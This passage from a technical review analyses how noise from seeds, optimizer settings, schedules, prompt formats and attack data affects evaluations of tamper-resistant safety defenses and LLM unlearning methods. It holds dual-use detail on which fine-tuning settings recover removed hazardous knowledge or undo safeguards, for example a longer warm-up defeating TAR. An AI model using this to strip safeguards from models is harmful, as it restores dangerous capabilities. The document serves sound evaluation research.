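| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 | 14.84 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 | 1.66 |
| Step size 5e-5 | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 | 20.06 |
| Step size 5e-5 | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 | 0.79 |

RepNoise wins both settings with seed 1, by about 12 and 25 points, but BECON wins both with each of the other two seeds. At step size 5e-5, BECON wins two of the three comparisons, yet the means are almost equal and RepNoise's is slightly lower. Every RepNoise run at that step size is more than 9 points from the RepNoise mean.

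The twelve scores form a crossed design of two defenses, two recipes and three seeds, so the variance formulas apply to them. The estimated variance components are 157 for seed, 1 for recipe, −3 for defense and −38 for defense-by-recipe. Seed noise could therefore produce any difference between the defenses in this table. An evaluator who had only the seed 1 column would instead have found RepNoise ahead by 18 points on average, with an apparent G of 0.78 for a test with one recipe.

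That calculation probably exaggerates how much seeds matter in general. Nguyen and colleagues picked these settings because RepNoise's first score was surprisingly good, and such scores tend to get worse on a second run. They also didn't rerun the settings where BECON had won. For example, RepNoise's score of 13.02 after five epochs comes from a single run, and given the noise in the table, we can't tell how typical it is. RepNoise had also beaten BECON by smaller margins at 50 epochs and at a step size of 5e-4, and those results also come from one seed.

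Other defenses have given much steadier scores. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) presents CLReg, an addition to existing unlearning methods that pushes a model's internal representations of forget-set text away from those of retain-set text. Tang and Khanna made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model forget some of TOFU's fictitious authors using SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, with and without CLReg, running three seeds each. They then fine-tuned every resulting model on 40 of the 400 forgotten examples and tracked how the probability of the forgotten answers rose over 64 steps. Their recovery score averages this rise over the attack, with 0 for no recovery and 1 for full recovery.

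| Unlearning method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.310 | 0.352 | 0.324 |
| SimNPO with CLReg | 0.241 | 0.218 | 0.224 |

Even the weakest result with CLReg is better than the strongest without it, so a single seed would have been enough to rank these two methods. But Tang and Khanna varied the seed for the unlearning and kept the attack identical. The attack was also brief, and its outcome was a smooth probability, whereas the outcome in the BECON experiments was a count of safe and unsafe answers. So the result does not imply that the attack's seed is unimportant, even for CLReg.

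### When some defenses are noisier than others

The formulas assume that σ²(s) is the same in every cell, but RepNoise and BECON do not fit this assumption. At step size 5e-5, the variance between RepNoise's runs is about 650 times that between BECON's, and at 20 epochs it is about 80 times. Each variance is a very rough estimate because it comes from only three runs. Still, if the two defenses were equally noisy and their scores were normally distributed, ratios at least this extreme would occur in only about 0.3% and 2.5% of comparisons, respectively.

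Averaging the four variances gives a common standard deviation of 12.5 points. This is far too large for BECON and too small for RepNoise. As long as every cell has the same number of runs, 12.5 is still a fair summary of the average noise, and a G coefficient based on it describes the set of defenses as a whole. The trouble starts when someone uses it to judge a particular pair. Taking only seed noise into account, the minimum detectable difference between two defenses with three seeds each would be:

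- about 1 point if both were as steady as BECON at step size 5e-5
- about 20 points with the common value
- about 32 points if both were as erratic as RepNoise in that setting

An evaluator who used the common value would therefore dismiss real differences between defenses whose scores vary little from run to run, and accept chance differences between defenses whose scores vary a lot. The evaluator also couldn't tell from it where further runs would help. Estimating a defense's average score with a standard error of at most 5 points would take about 16 runs for RepNoise in that setting, but only one for BECON.

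The noise very likely also depends on the recipe. Very weak attacks score near the bottom and very strong ones near the top, whatever the seed. In the BECON paper's single-seed results, TAR, RepNoise and BECON all score between 52% and 57% after 100 epochs, which leaves little room for the seed to change the result. Qi and colleagues found that attacks on TAR, which were erratic under the original settings, became consistent with a gentler start to training. An evaluator who estimates σ²(s) from one convenient cell and applies it to the rest could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate their noise. Readers can at least check when a paper publishes the score of every run, as the BECON and CLReg papers do.

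### Noise from the scoring

After fine-tuning, the model answers questions, and a person or a program grades the answers. Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used this setting to separate scoring noise from training noise. They fine-tuned two small models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Mistral, on harmless instruction data. Neither model had a tamper-resistance defense, so the results are little evidence about RepNoise or TAR, but the same method would work on them. The harm score was the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

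They first gave the same model the requests five times at temperature 0.7. The score varied between rounds, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. In one round, a fine-tuned model scolded a user who asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, and in another round the same model wrote the abuse. They then repeated the fine-tuning with five seeds. At temperature 0, any spread between the five resulting models comes from training, while at 0.7 sampling noise also contributes. In the most extreme case, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

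A simple bound shows how much of such a gap the random choice of words could explain. If a model fulfills a share p of n requests, and the requests themselves stay the same, then

standard deviation from sampling answers ≤ √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true value is usually lower, because many requests get the same verdict every time. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, the limit is 0.02, and the scores from five rounds would typically span less than 0.05. A gap of 0.09 is about twice that, which suggests that the training seed also contributed. But this was the widest gap among 20 combinations of model, data and training length, so it may be partly due to chance.

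The same bound applies to the BECON table. Its harm score uses 699 questions, so sampling the answers could add a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points. RepNoise's standard deviation of 15 to 20 points must therefore come almost entirely from other sources. BECON's, at 0.8 to 1.7 points, could be entirely scoring noise if Nguyen and colleagues sampled the answers.

Temperature can also raise or lower a score. The fine-tuned Llama models fulfilled more requests on average at 0.7 than at 0, while the Mistral models showed no clear change. But the Llama ranges across seeds overlapped heavily between the two temperatures, so Fraser and colleagues point out that a researcher with a single fine-tuned model might have found the opposite.

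The judge also adds errors. A language model judge with a temperature above 0 can give the same answer different verdicts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that judge temperature alone could move a measured attack success rate by as much as 54 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row. At temperature 0 the verdicts are repeatable, but they can still be wrong. The judge that Fraser and colleagues used had scored 0.81 for agreement with human annotators in earlier tests, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It still marked a request for political insults as fulfilled when the answer was a harmless remark about the economy. A fixed judge repeats mistakes like this in every run, so they never appear in the spread between seeds. If it misreads one defense's garbled answers more often than another's, it can change which defense ranks higher.

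Prompt format works in the same hidden way. Qi and colleagues put WMDP's biosecurity questions to three models that nobody had attacked: the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two versions of TAR that its developers had released. They varied whether the text began with a special start marker and whether they wrapped the question in the chat format that Llama expects. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Format | No defense | First TAR version | Second TAR version |
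|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Chat format | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Start marker | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Chat format and start marker | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

With the plain question, the first version of TAR appears to have removed 47 points of accuracy. With both additions, the gap is only 15 points. The start marker alone raised that version's score by 16 points but the undefended model's by only 2, so the effect of the format depends on the defense. When the researchers let the first version answer in free text and had GPT-4o or a person identify which option it chose, it scored above 45%, which shows that it still had knowledge the standard format had failed to elicit. The second version stayed near 25% in every format.

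Evaluators can find this problem only by scoring the same checkpoint in more than one format, since running more seeds would not have exposed it. The extra scoring needs no further training, so it takes very little compute.

### The seed used to build the defense

Training a defense also involves a random seed. When Qi and colleagues attacked the public RepNoise and TAR checkpoints, they varied only the attack seed, so their results describe those particular checkpoints. Tang and Khanna varied only the defense seed. Nguyen and colleagues do not specify whether their three seeds changed only the attack or also the defense's training.

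The seeds may have had some lasting effect on the scores. RepNoise did best with seed 1 and worst with seed 2 in both attack settings, and BECON's three seeds also ranked in the same order in both. If the noise in each score were independent, both defenses would show such agreement only one time in 36. Each seed may have produced a new defended checkpoint, and RepNoise's first checkpoint may really have been more resistant. Alternatively, each seed may have given the attacker a similar order of examples in both settings. Twelve scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

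Either way, the six RepNoise scores give less information than six independent ones would. The formula for G divides seed noise by the number of recipes times the number of seeds, on the assumption that the noise in each run is independent. If a seed's effect carries over across recipes, adding recipes doesn't average it out, and the right divisor is closer to the number of seeds alone.

To separate the sources, an evaluator can build several checkpoints with each defense, attack each checkpoint with several new seeds, and score each attacked model several times. For a fixed recipe, the error variance of a defense's average score is then

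σ²(checkpoint)/n_c + σ²(attack seed)/(n_c n_a) + σ²(scoring)/(n_c n_a n_q)

where n_c is the number of checkpoints, n_a the number of attack seeds per checkpoint, and n_q the number of times the evaluator scores each attacked model. Scoring again is cheap but shrinks only the last term. Nine attacks on one checkpoint and three attacks on each of three checkpoints reduce the attack-seed term equally, but only the latter design reduces the checkpoint term, to a third.

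Training the extra checkpoints is practical, at least for small models. Nguyen and colleagues needed 2.6 hours to apply RepNoise to Llama-2-7B, 2.7 hours for TAR and 5.7 hours for BECON.

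## Optimizer, step size and schedule

The optimizer, step size and schedule determine how far each weight moves at every step, and several defenses work by interfering with that movement. An attack on such a defense may score low only because its settings happened to suit the defense. Rerunning the attack with a new seed doesn't test for this, because the settings stay the same.

### How the settings change the path

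Unlearning moves the weights away from a place where the model could produce the forgotten material, and relearning moves them part of the way back. A simple picture of the ground in between is a valley that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. For plain gradient descent in such a valley, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, derive how much of the original move is left along any one direction:

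share of the move that remains = (1 − step size × curvature)^(number of steps)

The bracket contains the same multiplier that makes runs with different seeds drift apart or come together. Suppose step size times curvature is 0.01. After 100 steps, 37% of the unlearning remains. In a direction ten times flatter, 90% remains, so the defense seems to hold much better there. An attacker could make up the difference by raising the step size tenfold, but only if that doesn't push step size times curvature above 2 in a steeper direction. Above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last one did, and the weights diverge.

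The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and the flattest determines how many steps the attacker needs. Under plain gradient descent, the number of steps needed to undo a change in the flattest direction grows in proportion to the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. This simplified picture explains why a small step size can recover nothing while a large one wrecks the model, although real loss surfaces are less regular and their curvature changes as the weights move.

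The optimizer changes what a "step" is. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, is the plain rule applied to one batch at a time. Momentum adds a large part of the previous update to each new one, so movement in a consistent direction builds up, by as much as tenfold at the usual setting. Adam, of which AdamW is a variant, goes further:

update = −step size × (running average of gradients) / √(running average of squared gradients)

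If a defense makes every gradient a thousand times smaller, SGD's update also becomes a thousand times smaller, but Adam's hardly changes because its numerator and denominator shrink equally. A defense that only flattens the loss could therefore stop SGD while barely slowing Adam. Adam has more trouble correcting for uneven curvature, because it rescales each weight separately and a flat direction may combine many thousands of weights.

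The same step size moves weights by different amounts under different optimizers. With a step size of 0.0001, Adam moves a weight by roughly 0.0001 per step if its gradients are steady, whatever their size. SGD moves a weight whose gradient is 0.001 by only 0.0000001.

A schedule often begins with warm-up, which starts the step size near zero and raises it gradually to protect the model when the first gradients are unusually large. Decay later lowers the step size so that the weights can settle into a minimum instead of bouncing around it.

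### Defenses that slow relearning down

The formula suggests that a defense should place the unlearning where the attacker's training is slow to undo it. Xiao and colleagues use the formula to explain CIR, an existing technique that filters each unlearning update by removing the directions that many examples share. Under their assumptions, the remaining update lies mostly in directions where the loss curves gently. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, adding CIR to an unlearning method called MLP Breaking cut accuracy after relearning from 55.8% to 37.2%. With RMU the drop was much smaller, from 54.6% to 50.5%. The explanation covers only plain gradient descent with a small enough step size, so it predicts that relearning will take longer under a limited training budget, not that the knowledge is permanently lost.

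BECON, which is based on a similar idea, slowed harmful fine-tuning even though Nguyen and colleagues attacked it with AdamW, which rescales gradients. Such rescaling therefore does not always cancel this kind of protection.

Another defense did worse when the optimizer changed. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, published in April, measure how slowly a model relearns by adding up its excess error along the way:

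convergence delay = sum over relearning steps of (error at that step − lowest achievable error)

They prove that for gradient descent on a convex loss (one with a single valley), this delay can't exceed the condition number times the initial excess loss. They designed a defense to increase both factors. It raises the loss on the forget set. It also mixes a little random noise into the weights at every step, which should increase the condition number. Training on the retain set preserves the model's other abilities. On image classifiers, with gradient descent as the attacker's optimizer, the defended models relearned slowly and had accuracy close to that of a model retrained without the forgotten data.

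Tran and Woo also tried the idea on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, which they had to relearn with Adam because gradient descent alone does not train it. They added their two components, separately and together, to ESD and SalUn, two existing methods for removing unwanted concepts. Here are the results for the goal of preventing nude images:

| Method | Share of nude images before relearning | Delay under Adam (higher is better) |
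|---|---|---|
| ESD | 41% | 538 |
| ESD with both components | 33% | 517 |
| SalUn | 50% | 530 |
| SalUn with both components | 25% | 507 |

The additions look like improvements before relearning, but under Adam, models with them relearned faster than models without them. The same was true when Tran and Woo added either component alone. They attribute this to Adam's dynamics, which is plausible given how Adam treats small gradients. But the differences in delay are under 5%, and the model and task changed along with the optimizer. A clean test would be to run relearning on the same defended model with each optimizer. None of these experiments involved a language model, so they are only indirect evidence about the defenses that researchers in this field compare.

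### A defense that depended on a rough start

TAR seems to have worked partly by making early training unstable. Qi and colleagues recorded extremely large gradients and a jump in the loss during the first few steps of two attacks that TAR's developers had used. They suspect that the resulting oversized updates damaged the model, which then relearned poorly.

They tested this with a schedule that had a longer warm-up and also lowered the step size later in the run. The jump in the loss largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the removed biosecurity knowledge every time. They conclude that TAR's effectiveness "may rely on" instability in the first few gradient steps. They are right to be cautious, because either change could have contributed to the higher final scores. The smoother start must come from the longer warm-up, since the step size had not yet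 begun to decay. One of the two original attacks already had a warm-up, but it was evidently too short.

An early spike would also help explain why the same attack on TAR succeeded with some seeds and failed with others. If the first few updates nearly break the model, the order of the first few batches could determine whether it recovers.

TAR did obstruct some attacks, and it would have stopped an attacker who tried those settings once and gave up. But people routinely use warm-up in fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to defeating safeguards, so almost any sensible set of recipes includes it. A developer who tests only attacks without warm-up is measuring resistance to a narrow and rather clumsy kind of attack.

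Which weights the attacker trains can matter in a similar way. Two of the original TAR attacks differed only in that one trained all the weights and the other used LoRA. As Qi and colleagues point out, TAR's developers reported that the full-weight attack recovered only part of the knowledge, while the LoRA attack largely broke the safeguard.

The final score alone doesn't show this kind of fragility, but evaluators can look for it with little extra work by saving the loss curve of every attack. If the loss rises sharply at the start and the final score is low, the run may have failed because of a problem that a small change in the schedule would fix.

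### Three defenses under five step sizes

Each case study so far covers one defense. To see how much of the variation in scores comes from the defenses and how much from the attack settings, we need to compare several defenses under the same attacks. The appendix of the August 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues has two small tables that do this, one for step size and one for the optimizer.

The setup was the same in both. They took a Llama model with about one billion parameters, trained it on TOFU's fictitious authors and made it forget a tenth of them with RMU, NPO or FRP. They then attacked each defended model by fine-tuning it for one epoch on the forgotten and retained examples together. Every stage used the same seed, and every combination of defense and setting ran once. For the first table they used AdamW and varied only the step size. These are the extraction strengths afterwards,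 along with the RMU model's utility and the score of the reference model, which had never seen the forgotten facts before the attack:

| Step size | RMU | NPO | FRP | Reference model | RMU's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.060 | 0.581 |
| 5e-6 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.584 |
| 1e-5 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.068 | 0.587 |
| 2e-5 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.103 | 0.592 |
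| 5e-5 | 0.358 | 0.270 | 0.207 | 0.135 | 0.550 |
| 1e-4 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.445 |

The decomposition that follows is a new calculation from these published scores, with the three defenses as the objects of measurement and step size as the only facet. For the 15 attacked scores, the mean squares are 0.0436 for defense, 0.0354 for step size and 0.0133 for the interaction. The formulas for a crossed design then give:

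- σ²(d) = (0.0436 − 0.0133)/5 = 0.0061
- σ²(r) = (0.0354 − 0.0133)/3 = 0.0074
- σ²(dr) + σ²(s) = 0.0133

The last line combines interaction and seed noise because each cell has only one run. The second column of results below repeats the calculation with only the middle three step sizes, which Chen and colleagues count as effective attacks. G and Phi are for a test that uses a single step size.

| | All five step sizes | Middle three |
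|---|---|---|
| Defense | 23% | 76% |
| Step size | 28% | 2% |
| Interaction and seed noise | 50% | 22% |
| G | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Phi | 0.23 | 0.76 |

A single test would be nearly useless for ranking these defenses if all five step sizes are included, but fairly good if only the middle three are. This difference comes only from which step sizes are included, since the models and the scores in the shared rows are the same in both columns.

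### Why two rows make such a difference

Most of the interaction comes from changes in the gap between RMU and the average of the other two defenses as step size increases. RMU scores 0.05 below that average at the smallest step size, 0.33 and 0.39 above it at the next two, and 0.12 above it at the fourth. At the largest step size, the gap is practically zero. The formulas count these changes as interaction, even though RMU is clearly the weakest defense wherever the attack works.

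The gap closes in the two outer rows because the smallest step size hardly moves the weights and the largest damages the models. At 1e-4, RMU and NPO keep less than 80% of their utility, so a limit like the one Hossain and colleagues use would also disqualify the attack. All three defenses are within 0.03 of the reference model at that step size, so their scores there are very weak evidence of what any defense had hidden or removed.

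Tran and Woo measured relearning in image classifiers at three step sizes, each ten times the next. The unlearning methods ranked in largely the same order at all three. But when the task was to forget whole categories of images, the smaller step sizes brought the methods' scores so close together that they were hard to tell apart.

Based on the figures for all five settings, an evaluator would need about nine step sizes to reach a G of 0.8. Based on the middle three, two would be enough, so screening out useless settings saves far more work than averaging over them.

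One reason to distrust the higher figures, though, is that they depend heavily on RMU. Without RMU, G for NPO and FRP at the middle three step sizes is only slightly lower, at 0.70, but Phi drops to 0.25 and step size accounts for 64% of the variance. FRP still beats NPO at all three step sizes, but the level of either score depends mostly on the step size. FRP's score stays below 0.2 at two of the three step sizes and not at the third, so a developer and a rival could truthfully report conflicting results by choosing different step sizes.

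Another problem is that the rule for selecting settings requires at least one model's score to rise by 0.10. At a learning rate of 1e-5, only RMU met that threshold, rising by 0.43 compared with about 0.05 for NPO and 0.06 for FRP. This setting was included only because RMU failed, so the rule favors settings that make the defenses look different. A fairer rule would select settings by whether the attack works on an unlearned model outside the comparison.

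The results also depend on how we define the score. If we subtract each model's score before the attack, G rises from 0.31 to 0.44 across all five step sizes and from 0.78 to 0.82 across the middle three, because RMU starts lowest and usually finishes highest. If we instead subtract the reference model's score at each step size, G does not change, because we subtract the same amount from every defense, and Phi rises only from 0.23 to 0.25 across all five.

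### Five optimizers at one step size

For the second table, Chen and colleagues fixed the step size at 1e-4 and tested five optimizers, including Adafactor and Adagrad. Adafactor, a relative of Adam, saves memory by storing a compressed record of past gradients. Adagrad divides each update by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so its steps keep getting smaller.

| Optimizer | RMU | NPO | FRP | RMU's utility |
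|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.581 |
| AdamW | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 | 0.445 |
| SGD | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 | 0.581 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.574 |
| Adafactor | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.274 |
| Adagrad | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 | 0.590 |

Chen and colleagues say that three of these settings do not qualify as attacks, because both versions of SGD recovered almost nothing and Adafactor ruined the models. AdamW was hardly better, since it also damaged the models and recovered at most 0.099, from RMU, which is 0.001 below their threshold. Adagrad is the only clearly effective attack in the table.

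The same decomposition, also a new calculation, gives variance components of −0.0010 for defense, 0.0065 for optimizer and 0.0137 for interaction plus seed noise. With the negative defense estimate set to zero, the optimizer accounts for 32% of the variance, interaction plus seed noise accounts for 68%, and G and Phi are both 0.

RMU, NPO and FRP differ by 0.46 in the Adagrad row but by at most 0.06 in the other four, which is why the defense component is estimated as 0. One working attack is not enough to estimate how consistently defenses rank across attacks, so the 0 is best treated as a failed measurement rather than as evidence that the three defenses are equally resistant.

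Chen and colleagues introduce the table by saying that the attacker's optimizer matters more than the step size. Their experiment doesn't support that comparison, because they used the same step size, 1e-4, for every optimizer, and the same step size has a different effect with each one. It was too large for AdamW, which raised RMU's score to 0.611 at a fifth of that value. It was evidently far too small for SGD, since RMU's score and utility did not change at all, and adding momentum still left the score unchanged.

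Adagrad's success may also be due mostly to step size. If the gradients stay about the same size, its update after t steps is the original step size divided by √t. The average update is then about a fifth of the original step size over a 100-step run and about a tenth over 500 steps. Adagrad at 1e-4 would therefore have moved the weights about as much as AdamW does at 1e-5 to 2e-5, where AdamW was also effective. Adagrad's scores of 0.597, 0.208 and 0.137 fit this explanation, since all three lie between AdamW's results at those two step sizes.

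The choice of optimizer may have little effect here once the step size is suitable. The data are insufficient to confirm this because only AdamW ran at more than one step size. An evaluator would need to tune the step size for each optimizer before comparing them. Even then, optimizers might well differ against defenses that rely on small gradients or uneven curvature.

### How little three defenses can tell us

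Both decompositions are based on 15 scores, and with only three defenses, the estimate of σ²(d) is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.96 for all five step sizes and from 0.02 to 0.99 for the middle three. The two estimates of G, 0.31 and 0.78, show how weak and destructive settings affect the calculation, but they are not reliable values for this group of defenses, let alone for defenses in general.

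With only one seed, some of the 50% or 22% that the calculation assigns to interaction and noise could be chance. All the attacks share one training program, base model and benchmark, so Brennan's "problem of one" applies to those too.

The paper itself contains a hint of how large such hidden effects can be. The RMU and NPO checkpoints in these tables are not the ones in its main results, as Chen and colleagues note without explaining how they differ. The main results include an attack with the same base model, forget set, data, optimizer, step size and length as the 1e-5 row above. These are the scores for the two sets of checkpoints:

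| | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints in the step-size table | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Checkpoints in the main results | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.121 |

The order is the same, but NPO's score differs by 0.26, about twice as much as it varied across the three effective step sizes. The two NPO checkpoints may differ in training settings as well as seed, so this difference isn't an estimate of seed noise. However, the decomposition uses only one NPO checkpoint, and a different one could have changed the shares considerably.

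### Choosing a step size for each defense

Evaluators can search for the step size that works best for the attacker rather than average over step sizes. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Erase or Hide?* when they compared their own unlearning method with six others. They attacked each model at three step sizes, took the highest recovery, and averaged it over three runs. This keeps a defense from scoring well merely because the attack used one fixed step size that was too small.

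To find a sensible range, they first tried many step sizes on models unlearned with two simple methods. The most harmful step sizes were about ten times larger when they fine-tuned on part of the forget set than when they fine-tuned on ordinary instructions unrelated to it. An evaluator who chose a step size with one kind of data and reused it with the other could easily end up with an attack that recovers nothing or one that ruins the model.

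This procedure's weak point is that two methods determined the range for all seven. The best step size for an attacker can differ between defenses. In the table from Chen and colleagues, RMU's score peaks at 2e-5, while NPO's and FRP's peak at 5e-5. If the range stops short of a defense's peak, that defense will look stronger than it is. Checking whether the highest score falls at the edge of the range can reveal this problem. All three peaks in Chen and colleagues' table lie inside the range.

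## Attack data and length of training

An attacker also chooses what the model trains on and for how long. Papers often sum up these choices in one number called the attack's budget, which can refer to unique examples, tokens, optimizer steps or passes over the data. Two attacks can match on one of these and differ greatly on the others.

### Four meanings of "budget"

The batch size, which is the number of examples used in each step, connects the four:

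examples processed = steps × batch size

passes = examples processed / unique examples

tokens processed = examples processed × average length in tokens

Here are two invented attacks of 1,000 steps each:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 4 | 32 |
| Unique examples | 400 | 32,000 |
| Average length in tokens | 50 | 2,000 |
| Examples processed | 4,000 | 32,000 |
| Passes | 10 | 1 |
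| Tokens processed | 200,000 | 64 million |

A paper could describe both attack A and attack B as "1,000 steps", even though B processes 320 times as many tokens and needs roughly 320 times as much compute. Attack A trains on the same 400 short answers ten times, while attack B trains on far more material once.

Whether the number of steps, unique examples or repeated passes matters most probably depends on the defense. With an optimizer like AdamW, the number of steps and the step size together limit how far the weights can move, so steps matter for a defense that works by making relearning slow. If the model has truly lost the knowledge, the attacker has to teach it again, and the number of unique examples limits how much the model can learn. Repeated passes help a model memorize exact wording, so they should raise extraction strength more than multiple-choice accuracy.

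Published attacks vary even more than the invented ones. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) ran some of the longest, on models trained without most of the hazardous material. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) used much shorter attacks to compare eleven open-weight models.

| Attack | Steps | Batch size | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Khanna | 64 | 4 | 256 |
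| Fan and colleagues, forget set | 100 | 4 | 400 |
| Fan and colleagues, unrelated tasks | 250 | 32 | 8,000 |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | 500 | 8 | 4,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, harmful requests | 1,218 | 16 | about 19,500 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology papers | up to 10,000 | 16 | up to 160,000 |

Fan and colleagues' unrelated-task attack has half as many steps as Dahlgren and Muhamed's but processes twice as many examples. It also processes twenty times as many as Fan and colleagues' own attack on the forget set, which makes it even harder to say why NPO and RMU ranked differently under those two attacks. Tang and Khanna's attack is small in every respect except the number of passes over the data. It has only 40 unique examples, so the model sees each one about six times.

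### Five lengths of the same attack

The step-size comparison by Chen and colleagues used attacks of one epoch. They also kept the step size at 1e-5 and varied the length, with the same kind of data and the same three defenses. These are the extraction strengths:

| Length | RMU | NPO | FRP | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| 1 epoch | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 | 0.068 |
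| 2 epochs | 0.649 | 0.200 | 0.161 | 0.084 |
| 3 epochs | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 | 0.097 |
| 5 epochs | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 | 0.126 |
| 10 epochs | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 | 0.365 |

None of these attacks ruined a model. Even after ten epochs, each model's utility was about the same as before the attack or higher.

The following decomposition is again a new calculation from the published scores, with length as the only facet. The mean squares are 0.3122 for defense, 0.1724 for length and 0.0082 for the interaction, which gives:

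- σ²(d) = (0.3122 − 0.0082)/5 = 0.0608
- σ²(r) = (0.1724 − 0.0082)/3 = 0.0547
- σ²(dr) + σ²(s) = 0.0082

The first column of results below shows these components as shares of the total. The second repeats the calculation after subtracting the reference model's score at each length, and the third leaves out RMU. G and Phi are calculated for a test that uses a single length.

| | All three defenses | Reference subtracted | NPO and FRP only |
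|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 49% | 73% | 2% |
| Length | 44% | 17% | 98% |
| Interaction and seed noise | 7% | 10% | under 1% |
| G | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Phi | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.02 |

FRP beats NPO and NPO beats RMU at all five training lengths. Step size affected the ranking more, with interaction and noise making up 22% of the variance even among the effective settings.

For NPO and FRP, nearly all the variance in the score comes from the length of training. FRP scores 0.203 after three epochs, and NPO scores 0.200 after two. If one paper reported FRP's score after five epochs and another reported NPO's after one, the scores would be 0.318 and 0.137, and NPO, the weaker defense, would look much stronger. A score after fine-tuning therefore means very little unless the paper also gives the length of training.

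Part of the increase comes from new learning, since the reference model's score also rises with length. Subtracting that score reduces the share due to length from 44% to 17%. This correction is rough, because the effects of new learning and recovery may not be additive, and RMU had almost reached the maximum score of 1.

The 44% also depends on the range of training lengths, and it falls to 16% without the ten-epoch row. Someone who studied only attacks of one to five epochs would conclude that length matters much less.

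With three defenses, the 95% confidence interval for G is wide, from 0.51 to just under 1. The 7% for interaction and noise may also be too low. Chen and colleagues used one seed throughout, so the longer attacks probably began with the same examples in the same order as the shorter ones. If so, a lucky or unlucky start would affect all five scores for a defense, and its effect would enter the formulas as a real property of that defense.

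Some defenses respond to attack length very differently from others. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) presents an unlearning method called margin calibration and tests it at seven attack budgets, the largest a hundred times the smallest. It scores the methods with ROUGE, which measures how closely a model's answers match the original wording. Scores for the comparison methods rose toward the maximum that an attack could recover, while margin calibration stayed at or below 0.33 at every budget. This widening gap is an interaction between defense and attack length, even though the order of the defenses never changed. A short attack would have understated margin calibration's advantage.

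Evaluators can also report how long an attack takes to reach a fixed score. In the table from Chen and colleagues, extraction strength reaches 0.20 within one epoch for RMU, after two for NPO and after about three for FRP. This measure suits defenses that only claim to slow an attacker down, and it ensures that the length of training is reported.

### Forgotten, related and unrelated data

An attacker who has the forgotten material can train on it directly. Others might use related text, such as material on the same subject without the removed facts, or unrelated text. Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that even loosely related text can reverse unlearning. In one example, a model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books reproduced passages from them after being trained on general information about the series.

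The way gradients work helps explain this. In the layers that hold most of a language model's weights,

gradient for a weight = error signal at its output × activity at its input

If the attacker's text produces no activity at a weight's input, the weight's gradient is zero and fine-tuning leaves it roughly unchanged. Text that activates the same parts of the model as the forgotten material can change those weights even if it contains none of the forgotten facts. Chen and colleagues designed FRP around this idea, so that an attacker with only retained text has trouble changing the weights that FRP removes. They note that the argument is approximate and that it weakens if the attacker also has the forgotten text.

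Fine-tuning on ordinary data can also repair a model damaged by unlearning. Gradient ascent unlearns by raising the loss on the forget set. When Chen and colleagues used it to remove 5% of TOFU's fictitious authors from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, utility dropped to 0.002. One epoch of fine-tuning on the retained examples, which included none of the forgotten facts, restored utility to 0.596 and raised extraction strength from 0.039 to 0.276. One epoch on the forgotten examples alone raised utility to only 0.078 and extraction strength to only 0.045.

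The main experiments of Chen and colleagues compare three kinds of attack data on five defenses that left the model usable. Besides NPO, RMU and FRP, they include GradDiff, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and SP, which removes whole neurons that are more active on forgotten text. These are the extraction strengths after one epoch for models that had unlearned a twentieth of the authors:

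| Model size and attack data | GradDiff | NPO | RMU | SP | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, retained only | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.512 | 0.210 | 0.086 |
| 1 billion, forgotten only | 0.174 | 0.135 | 0.356 | 0.234 | 0.081 |
| 1 billion, both | 0.462 | 0.339 | 0.733 | 0.285 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion, retained only | 0.385 | 0.101 | 0.073 | 0.341 | 0.116 |
| 3 billion, forgotten only | 0.384 | 0.138 | 0.102 | 0.486 | 0.132 |
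| 3 billion, both | 0.543 | 0.259 | 0.733 | 0.494 | 0.183 |

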